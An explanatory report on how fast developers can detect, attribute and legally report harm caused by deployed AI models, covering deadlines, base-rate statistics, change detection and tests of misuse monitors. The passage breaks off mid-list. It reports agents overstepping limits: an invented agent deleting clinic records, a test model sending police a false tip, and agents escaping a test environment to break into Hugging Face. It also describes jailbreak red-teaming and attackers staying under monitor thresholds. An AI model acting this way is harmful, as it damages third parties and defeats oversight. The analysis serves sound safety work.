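# How quickly a developer can tell that its deployed AI model caused harm

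## Harm, detection, attribution and the legal deadlines

Developers of AI models such as Claude and GPT increasingly have to report serious harm that involves their models. Before reporting, a developer must notice the harm and establish that its model contributed to it. How long this takes depends partly on the technical means available and partly on who holds the records. The legal deadlines mostly start only after both steps are done.

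The developer may well be the last to learn that its model caused harm. Business customers commonly use a model through software that sends requests to the developer's servers and receives the model's outputs. The developer does not see what happens next, because it happens in the systems of the deployer, the organisation that runs the model in its own product or work. Some deployers have a contract for zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their requests and outputs. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without using the developer's servers. The person harmed often does not know that a model was involved, or whose it was, and so complains to a clinic or a bank rather than to the developer.

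### Five moments between a harm and a report

Five events mark the delay: the harmful event, the first signal that something is wrong, the recognition that harm has occurred, the attribution of the harm to a particular model, and the report to the people affected or to an authority. The detection delay is the time from the harmful event to the developer's own recognition of the harm. An invented case shows how these events can happen at different times.

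A software company sells clinics an assistant for patient records. The assistant is an agent, meaning a model that takes actions through tools, and it can run commands on the clinic's database. The software company pays the model's developer for access. On day 0, a receptionist asks the agent to merge duplicate files, and the agent deletes 1,400 records that were not duplicates. The clinic and the software company now both hold evidence. The records are missing from the clinic's database, and the delete command is in the software company's action log, which stores requests to the agent, its actions and their results. The text of the command also passed through the developer's servers, where it looked routine because records tools often delete duplicates.

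The first signal, which only the clinic's staff could notice, comes on day 3, when a nurse cannot open a chart and blames the network. On day 9 a doctor, working without the deleted allergy note, prescribes penicillin to a patient who ends up in intensive care. On day 12 the clinic's IT contractor compares the database with a backup and finds the records gone, but the clinic suspects a botched update. The software company reads its log on day 20 and finds the command that deleted them. Its message to the developer sits in the support queue until day 30, when an employee understands what it describes. The developer's detection delay is therefore 30 days, although the clinic recognised the harm on day 12.

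Attribution takes longer still. The software company switches between models from two developers, and its log records the name of the product but not the model or version behind it. The developer's staff have to match times and request identifiers against their own server records, if they kept any. They finish on day 41 and report on day 45. The total is a plain sum:

30 days (event to recognition) + 11 days (recognition to attribution) + 4 days (attribution to report) = 45 days.

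The markers can come in a different order. When a developer's own monitor detects a user asking for help with a fraud, the developer knows from the start which model is involved but may never learn whether anyone lost money. Some events also cause no harm. If the database had rejected the delete command, the episode would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and people outside the software company might never have heard of it.

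### Attribution and causation

Attribution means establishing that a particular model, version or account produced the output or action behind a harm. Causation is the further claim that without the model the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller. In the clinic case, a matching request identifier establishes attribution, but not whether the patient would have received penicillin anyway. Perhaps nobody had ever entered the allergy, or the clinic could have restored the backup on day 3 and did not, or the doctor should have asked about allergies. Establishing causation takes medical records and testimony, which the developer does not hold and may have no right to see.

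Attribution and causation also need different kinds of evidence. Attribution means matching an output to the model that produced it. Investigators can use logs for this or, where logs are missing, look for a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is a statistical pattern deliberately put into a model's outputs so that they can be recognised later. A fingerprint is a feature of a model's behaviour that distinguishes it from other models without having been added to each output. Causation requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the model, which logs do not record.

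Under the EU code of practice, a developer is meant to file its initial incident report without waiting for proof that its model caused the harm. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the available evidence of the model's involvement, each to the best of the developer's knowledge. The analysis of root causes can follow later. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

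### Misuse, unintended action and gradual harm

How soon anyone notices a harm depends heavily on what kind of harm it is. When a person misuses a model, the first evidence is the request itself. A user who asks for working ransomware types that request into a system the developer runs, so misuse monitoring (automatic and human checks of requests and outputs for forbidden uses) can raise an alarm before there is a victim. It is hard to separate real misuse from false positives, which are alarms with no harm or misuse behind them. The share of alarms that are true is the monitor's precision, which depends strongly on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly harmful. A careful criminal can also split the work into requests that each look innocent.

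When an agent does something unintended, the request that led to it may look ordinary, as the receptionist's did. The signs of harm are in the action log and the damaged system, so the deployer and the victim see them first. Conventional security definitions fit such cases badly. US federal law defines a cybersecurity incident partly as an event that jeopardises information "without lawful authority", but the clinic's agent had authority through a valid password and permission to delete. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises filings in which both Anthropic and Microsoft told the US standards agency NIST that the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

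The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since defined the term "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. A control incident occurs when an agent, without instructions from anyone, does something serious that breaches its operator's explicit or implied limits. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. If someone had hidden a malicious instruction in a patient file and the agent had obeyed it, the agencies would treat the deletion as instructed, and so not primarily as a control incident. The clinic would see the same empty database in either case and could distinguish the two only by checking the log.

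Gradual harm to users may occur without any distinct incident. Suppose that long conversations with a chatbot deepen some users' depression. There may be no single message that breaks a rule, the users may not connect their state with the chatbot, and their doctors see one patient at a time. Any signal would be a difference between groups of users over months. Incident rules handle such harm poorly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the Californian and European rules by Gomez and colleagues, who found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no duty to report near misses.

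### The deadlines

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law of its kind, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes its main definitions from SB 53 and comes into force a year later. Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU has two regimes. Article 73 of its AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that put a finished system on the market for a sensitive use. The code of practice covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

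| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | Since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53, urgent cases | Developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
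| New York RAISE Act, urgent cases | Developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider establishes a causal link or its reasonable likelihood; the outer limit counts from awareness of the incident | Immediately; at most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | Originally August 2026; postponement proposed |
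| EU code of practice | Developer becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; the underlying legal duty dates from August 2025 |

The California reporting deadlines come from Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The statute also lets members of the public report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer can amend its report when it learns more, so filing early with incomplete facts is less risky than it may seem.

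The state thresholds are high, so many of the harms that a deployed model could plausibly cause carry no state deadline. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists what counts as a critical safety incident in New York: tampering with a model's parameters, stealing them, or losing control of a model, if the result is death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A catastrophic risk means more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The deletion of 1,400 patient records is none of these. The patient in intensive care might bring the case within the law, but a lawyer could argue that an agent using permissions it had was never out of control.

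The date Article 73 takes effect is unsettled. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice of 26 September 2025, announced that the rules would apply from August 2026 and invited comments on draft guidance until 7 November. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so the proposal would postpone most of its effect. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues cited the policy analyst Anton Leicht's complaint that the Act's implementation has slipped repeatedly. Neither the original August 2026 date nor the 2025 draft guidance is a safe basis for a compliance plan.

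### The US federal position and OpenAI's own targets

No federal statute sets a comparable deadline. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters article from September 2026, found no broad duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Under general law, public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they determine that it is material to investors, and all fifty states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. Neither rule was written for a loss of data like the clinic's.

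The government took a harder tone in October, when the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Yet the task force's first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and the system for developers to send their warnings had not yet been built, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The demand for an immediate remedy is also hard to enforce because nobody has defined when the time to respond begins.

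The three agencies' practices, published the day after that meeting, are voluntary too. They include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties, and having developers set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents. In the clinic's case, such a channel could have saved some of the ten days between when the software company read its log and when the developer understood the message. However, the practices mainly address training and evaluation, and extending them to deployers is only a possibility. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), the task force met on 12 November and discussed standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and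 emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, which is still well short of setting a deadline.

OpenAI has set its own targets for disclosing misalignment, which is roughly a model's pursuit of something other than what its developer or user intended. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September 2026, lets any employee flag a suspected case. Safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report a target of six business days to public disclosure for a case that is ready, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and an unspecified longer period for complex cases, which will generally involve third parties. Security and legal obligations can delay the details further. The clinic's case involves two outside companies and a patient, so it would almost certainly be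 assigned to the track with no specified time limit. The targets can only matter once an employee has noticed something to flag.

### What each trigger leaves out

A trigger is the event from which a legal deadline is counted, and the choice of trigger matters more than the number of days. Suppose that the patient's injury makes the clinic's case reportable under every rule in the table. Under California's wording, the developer has 15 days from discovery to report it. If discovery means understanding that harm occurred and that the developer's model was probably involved, the 15 days start on day 30 and the report is due on day 45. If discovery also requires confirmed attribution, they start on day 41 and the report is due on day 56. On either reading, the first 30 days don't count toward the deadline, so a developer that ran no monitoring, learned of the injury from a newspaper a year later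 and reported it within two weeks would have met the deadline.

The same gap appears in a real incident that occurred during a developer's testing, not customer use. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that at least three clocks run in such a case. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months, but a deadline counted from discovery would have covered only the last days of it.

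Rules other than the deadlines also put some pressure on developers to detect harm faster. Both states require large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Wiley notes that New York can fine a developer that fails to follow its own published framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York could therefore fine a developer that promised daily checks and made none, even if it reported incidents promptly.

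New York's second trigger, "reasonable belief", prevents a developer from delaying the deadline by postponing its formal finding. Once the developer's employee has read the software company's message on day 30, with a log excerpt that points to the model, the developer arguably has the facts it needs. The 72 hours then end on day 33, even if the committee responsible for the formal finding doesn't meet until day 41. However, the trigger depends on what the developer has learned, and the wording does not mention what it would have learned from better monitoring.

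Article 73 goes further by requiring the provider to report as soon as there is a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. The provider therefore cannot wait until the question about the penicillin is settled, and some reports will concern harms that turn out to have had other causes. The outer limit of 15 days runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so any investigation has to fit within that period. A provider might object, with some justification, that it cannot be aware of a "serious incident" until it knows that its system was involved, because the Act defines the term as a failure of an AI system that leads to harm.

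The article also counts awareness by the deployer "where applicable", which could matter most. Under the Act, the clinic is the deployer and the software company, which sells the finished product, is the provider. If the product counted as high-risk and the clinic's knowledge on day 12 started the reporting period, the software company would have to report by day 27. By then it would have had its own log for a week, and the model's developer would not hear of the case for another three days.

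## What statistics says about detecting rare harm

None of these deadlines limits the time a developer may take to discover a harm. Better software can shorten that time, but only up to a point. When harm is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, and when the signal is weak, it takes time to tell a real increase in harm from chance.

### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day and one in a million, or 100 a day, is harmful. Suppose also that an automatic detector flags 95% of the harmful conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones. These figures are hypothetical. Each day the detector would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, would be 95 / 100,095, or slightly under 0.1%.

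Bayes' rule gives the general form:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of harmful cases that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. When b is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on f. A detector that caught all 100 harmful conversations would still have a precision of about 0.1%, whereas cutting false positives tenfold would raise it to about 0.9%.

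Low precision causes delay because somebody has to read what the detector flags. At five minutes each, 100,000 conversations would take more than 1,000 people a full working day to read. A team that could read only a random 1,000 of them would find about one of the 95 harmful ones.

Computer security researchers ran into this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. If a detector caught every intrusive record and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be true. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose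 faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Reviewers whose whole job is to read flagged conversations may well tolerate more false alarms than that, but each one still takes up some of their limited time.

### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is to run a second check on whatever the first one flags, as in the two-stage scan Anthropic ran on its own agents' transcripts. If the second check has the same error rates, it keeps about 90 of the 95 harmful conversations and about 100 of the 100,000 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.1% to 47%, and two people can read the roughly 190 conversations that remain in a day.

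This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, meaning that the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the first check flagged it. The table shows how precision changes if this assumption is wrong.

| Checks applied | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
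| Both, with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Both, if the second repeats 5% of the first's false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Both, if the second repeats 20% of the first's false alarms | 90 | 20,000 | 0.4% |

The assumption often fails because the first check's false alarms are not a random sample of harmless conversations. They include the novelist's poisoning scene, the nurse's question about lethal doses and the lecturer's malware exercise, which all look like misuse to almost any reader. Two language models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes when they read the same text. A second check is more likely to err independently if it uses different evidence, such as the account's history or the action log. It still can't recover the five harmful conversations that the first check missed, because it never receives them.

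Another remedy is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for the same dilemma, in which responding to every signal costs too much and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Five doubtful flags on an account in a week may justify an investigation even though a single flag means little, but the harm can continue during that week.

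### How long a rise in complaints takes to detect

The downside of waiting is easiest to calculate for a stream of complaints, where no single complaint proves much but a lasting increase would. Change detection, a field of statistics, deals with this problem. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe its central trade-off: a "trigger-happy" procedure raises too many false alarms, and one set too strictly to avoid them reacts late.

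Early control charts, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories, were used to compare each new measurement with a fixed limit, without using the earlier ones. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time, a procedure called CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

Suppose that a developer normally receives an average of 2 complaints a day and wants to know if the average rises to 4. The complaints arrive independently of one another, so the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution. CUSUM then works as follows:

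1. Each day, calculate how much more probable that day's count would be at 4 a day than at 2 a day, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. For x complaints, this comes to 0.693x − 2. Two complaints give −0.61, which is evidence against a rise, and five give +1.47.
2. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that a long quiet period cannot cancel out later evidence of a rise.
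3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

The threshold controls how often false alarms occur. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that setting it to the logarithm of the desired time between false alarms guarantees that time on average. For one false alarm a year, the threshold is ln 365, or about 5.9. This works because, if no rise has happened, a sum started on any given day has at most a 1 in 365 chance of ever reaching 5.9.

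Here is an invented run of eight days, starting on the day the average rises to 4:

| Day | Complaints | Evidence from that day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1.47 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.08 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.77 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.61 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 6 | +2.16 | 3.86 |
| 6 | 4 | +0.77 | 4.64 |
| 7 | 3 | +0.08 | 4.71 |
| 8 | 5 | +1.47 | 6.18 (alarm) |

No single day in this example stands out, because even at the old average, about six days a year would have six or more complaints. To keep false alarms below one a year, a rule that judged each day separately would need a threshold of eight complaints. After the rise, a day with at least eight complaints would take about 20 days to occur on average.

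The expected delay follows from the same numbers. After the rise, an average day adds 4 × 0.693 − 2 = 0.77 to the total, so reaching 5.9 takes about 8 days. In general:

delay ≈ ln(permitted time between false alarms) / information gained per day

The information gained per day is the average evidence from each day after the change, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) showed that no procedure can beat this delay as the permitted false alarms become very rare. Lorden measured delay in the worst case, over every possible moment of change and every possible history before it. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same limit for a milder measure that averages over the history, so the limit does not come from the strictness of Lorden's measure. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes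 in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proved that Page's procedure is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, even when false alarms are not very rare. A developer that has only the daily counts therefore cannot get a faster detector than Page's procedure, although it can look for more informative data.

Now suppose complaints are rarer and rise from 0.1 to 0.2 a day, or from one every ten days to one every five. The rate has again doubled, but each day provides only a twentieth as much information (0.039), so the formula gives a delay of about 153 days.

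The information in other kinds of data varies even more widely. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to detecting when a language model starts to make things up. The measured signals supply about 3.5 units of information per token (a word or piece of a word), so the minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens if one false alarm per hundred tokens is acceptable. At the other extreme, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a shift in an average by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift was invisible on a plot of the data, and a closely related procedure needed about 500 samples to detect it.

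### How far to trust the formula

The delay formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare, and one a year is not rare enough for the rare complaints. With the threshold at 5.9, they would produce a false alarm only about once in 30 years, so a developer that accepts one a year can set the threshold much lower. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) gives finer approximations, which put the delays at about 6 days for the rise from 2 to 4 and about 46 days for the rise from 0.1 to 0.2. The simple formula's delay is therefore slightly too long for the frequent complaints and about three times too long for the rare ones. The finer figures are also approximate, because they ignore how far the last day's evidence overshoots the threshold.

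The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so a stricter limit on false alarms adds fairly little delay. By the simple formula, allowing one false alarm in ten years instead of one a year adds 3 days to the detection of a rise from 2 to 4. This matters to a developer that tracks complaints separately by product, country and type of harm. A thousand such series with one false alarm a year each would produce nearly three false alarms a day. Limiting the whole set to one false alarm a year would lengthen the delay in each series from about 8 days to about 17.

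A less obvious weakness of CUSUM is that the developer must assume a size for the rise. *Poisson-FOCuS* (2022), which uses the method to find gamma-ray bursts in counts from space, notes that CUSUM loses power when the real intensity is far from the assumed one. If complaints rise from 2 to 2.5 a day but the developer has tuned the procedure to a rise to 4, the average day adds −0.27 to the running total. The total keeps returning to zero, and only a chance run of high counts will set off the alarm. Lorden dealt with this by testing many possible sizes at once, which requires a somewhat higher threshold but achieves the same delay in the limit.

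The normal rate of complaints also changes for reasons unrelated to harm, such as weekends, holidays and product launches. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) adapted CUSUM to a call centre's daily and seasonal patterns and found it robust, provided that its users understand its limits. Growth is probably a bigger problem for AI developers. If the number of users doubles in six months, complaints will double too, even if the model is no more harmful, so the developer has to measure complaints per conversation. A new model version can also change how people use the product and how often they complain, so the developer may have no settled normal rate right after a release, when it most needs one.

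### What zero cases can show

A developer that finds no cases of harm can use the rule of three to estimate how common the harm could still be. If no cases appear among n independent observations, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the probability of seeing no cases, which is about e^(−np) when the true rate is p and falls to 5% when np is about 3.

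Suppose reviewers read 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and find nothing harmful. The true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which would mean 3,000 harmful conversations a day if the model has 100 million conversations a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the reviewers would have to read 3 million conversations without finding a harmful one. The rule also applies to time, so after a month without a complaint, the true average could still be 0.1 complaints a day.

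All of this assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they recognise only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, therefore advises asking how thorough the search for harm was, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

Drug regulators use the rule when a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that their guidance favours estimating the frequency as 3/n, where n is the number of people who took the drug in trials, over estimating it from the number of reports sent in by doctors and patients. If 3,000 people took the drug in trials and none had the side effect, the estimate is 1 in 1,000, even if the real frequency is far lower. Regulators accept this overestimate rather than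 rely on reports that cover an unknown share of cases.

AI developers face the same difficulty with complaints, because the absence of a complaint does not confirm that no harm occurred. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example: if 99% of a city's residents report that they had none, burglary is at least rare, but if only 10% answer, the same result is much weaker evidence. A developer with 50 million users and no complaints therefore cannot use 50 million as the sample size in the rule of three. It can count only the users who would have complained if harm had occurred, and it rarely knows how many there are.

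### Silent victims, adaptive attackers and single reports

A rise in harm also takes longer to detect when few victims report it. Suppose harmful events increase from 2 to 4 a day, but only one victim in twenty complains to the developer. Complaints then rise from 0.1 to 0.2 a day, and by the finer approximations the developer needs about 46 days to detect the change, compared with about 6 if every victim complained. Complaints made to a deployer, such as a bank or clinic, reduce this delay only if the deployer passes them on. Publicity can inflate the count, since a newspaper story may double the number of complaints without any change in the harm.

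Lorden's bound applies to changes that do not depend on the detector, but a person misusing a model may adapt to the detector. Ramtin and colleagues analysed an attacker who knows how many false alarms the defender tolerates and chooses a change just small enough to stay hidden. The detection delay then grows in proportion to the permitted time between false alarms, rather than to its logarithm. If the defender tolerates one false alarm a year, the attacker can remain unnoticed for on the order of a year, and the detector is hardly better than one that raises an alarm once a year regardless of the data.

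The attacker has to keep the daily harm small, but the total can still be large. In one version of the model, where daily damage is proportional to the shift in the average, total damage grows with the square root of the permitted time between false alarms. A defender who makes false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore allows about ten times as much damage. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives an upper limit on how many events above a reference rate can occur before its monitor raises an alarm, whatever pattern the attacker chooses. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes the monitor is set up to cover. It applies only to events that the monitor counts, so it does not constrain an attacker whose requests all pass as harmless.

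A single report can be enough to detect some harms. The software company's message about the clinic's 1,400 deleted records included a log excerpt that pointed to the model. If such a message would arrive by mistake only once in a thousand years, it carries about 12.8 units of evidence, more than twice the threshold of 5.9, and would justify an alarm on the day someone read it. The message had been in a support queue for ten days, and no statistical method could have shortened that delay.

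## Tests of the monitors that watch for misuse

Misuse monitoring can raise an alarm within seconds, without relying on reports from outside the developer. An alarm means that someone asked for something forbidden or that the model began to produce it, but it does not show that anyone was harmed.

### From a request to a suspended account

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes the company's checks for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. OpenAI first trains the model to refuse such requests. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then checks whether a message touches on any of these areas. If it does, a slower model works out what kind of threat the answer would pose and blocks high-risk answers. For riskier uses, other classifiers read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as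 it writes. If these classifiers find signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer, runs a separate check, and then resumes or blocks it.

In the later steps, OpenAI may give an account that passes a risk threshold a deeper automated review, and in some cases a person reads the material. The company can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, withdraw certain capabilities, or suspend or ban it. Repeated attempts count as evidence, so this process often cannot finish until a pattern has built up. The card gives no times, and those in the table are rough estimates.

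| Stage | What it examines | Likely time | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers during the answer | One exchange, or the conversation so far | Seconds | Blocked answer |
| Monitor running alongside an agent | The agent's reasoning and actions | Seconds to minutes | Paused or ended task |
| Account scoring | Many conversations from one account | Hours to days | Stricter blocking, closer review |
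| Human review | Flagged conversations and the account's history | Days | Suspension, ban or referral to the authorities |

A deployer complicates the account stage, because thousands of people may use its product through a single account with the developer. OpenAI lets deployers, but doesn't require them to, attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, so that it can act against one person rather than the whole product.

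### Anthropic's classifiers on live traffic

The best-documented tests concern the first row of the table. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. The system used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from the Claude.ai website, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

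Anthropic's next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needed far less computation. It replaced the two separate classifiers with checks that read each answer together with the request. A linear probe, a very simple calculation on the model's activations, screens every exchange with almost no extra computation and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The team ran this system for a month from 1 December 2025 on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment, meaning its verdicts did not affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%.

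The team paid outsiders to attack the system so that it could measure what the system missed. The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares the four designs the team tested.

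| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

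The new design clearly uses much less computation, but its gain in accuracy is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so most of the improvement probably came from something other than the new design. The number of vulnerabilities found is also so small that the difference between the designs could be due to chance. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time.

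The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, which here means an attack that gets answers to all eight questions. The paid attackers also found none for the design with a small and a larger classifier, but experts working outside the payment scheme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. Finding no universal jailbreak with a fixed amount of effort is therefore weak evidence about what a more determined group could do.

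A second monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe reads the model's activations and the classifiers read only the text, which probably explains the difference.

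The share of real misuse that the system catches is unknown, because nobody labelled the 99.95% of live traffic it let through to see how many exchanges were harmful. The refusal rate is close to the false-positive rate if misuse is very rare, but not identical to it, because some of the refused requests were presumably harmful.

A rate of 0.05% also has different consequences for blocking and for investigation. At 100 million requests a day, the system would refuse 50,000. Most of those users would lose one answer, which a developer may well accept. But if staff had to read all 50,000 requests to find out who was planning an attack, they would face the same backlog as the reviewers in the earlier base-rate example.

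### Error rates in the 2026 system cards

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, has published one of the few pairs of figures showing how often safeguards catch harmful requests and how often they stop harmless ones. It tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, using biological requests it had sorted in advance. According to OpenAI, the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 66.2% and 99%. The newer system therefore missed about half as many harmful requests but stopped nearly five times as many harmless ones. These figures combine the model's own refusals with the monitor's blocks, and SecureBio chose the requests, so the rates would not apply to ordinary traffic.

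OpenAI tests the monitor on deliberately hard cases: borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from its investigators, and artificial examples of behaviour it has not yet seen. This is useful for comparing versions of the monitor, but it cannot show what share of alarms in ordinary use are correct. That also depends on the base rate, or how common the harm is, which OpenAI has estimated for some kinds of content. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it used real conversations with an earlier model to estimate that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy before any other safeguard acted. The remaining 0.0466% is about one output in 2,100. If harm were that common, the detector in the earlier example would have a precision of about 31% instead of 0.1%.

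Developers set their monitors more strictly as models become more dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. A triggered safeguard passes the question to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so after a false alarm the user still gets an answer, but a weaker one. Anthropic reported that the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but accepted that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses. If close to one session in twenty sets off an alarm, an alarm alone is almost no evidence of misuse.

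### OpenAI's review system and the Hugging Face incident

Testing monitors on the records of a real incident avoids one weakness of invented cases, because the harm is known to have happened. OpenAI ran such a test on a July 2026 incident in which agents in an internal evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers during that evaluation, so the test shows what those safeguards might have noticed, not how they performed in a public deployment.

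One of the systems tested was auto-review, which OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. The agent normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. When it wants to do something outside the sandbox, a second model considers the user's intent and the likely effects, and approves or rejects the action before it happens. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, had measured its error rates in the spring:

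- On real requests from OpenAI's own staff in March 2026, all of which a user had approved, it approved 99.1%. The other 0.9% are an upper limit on its false alarms, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.
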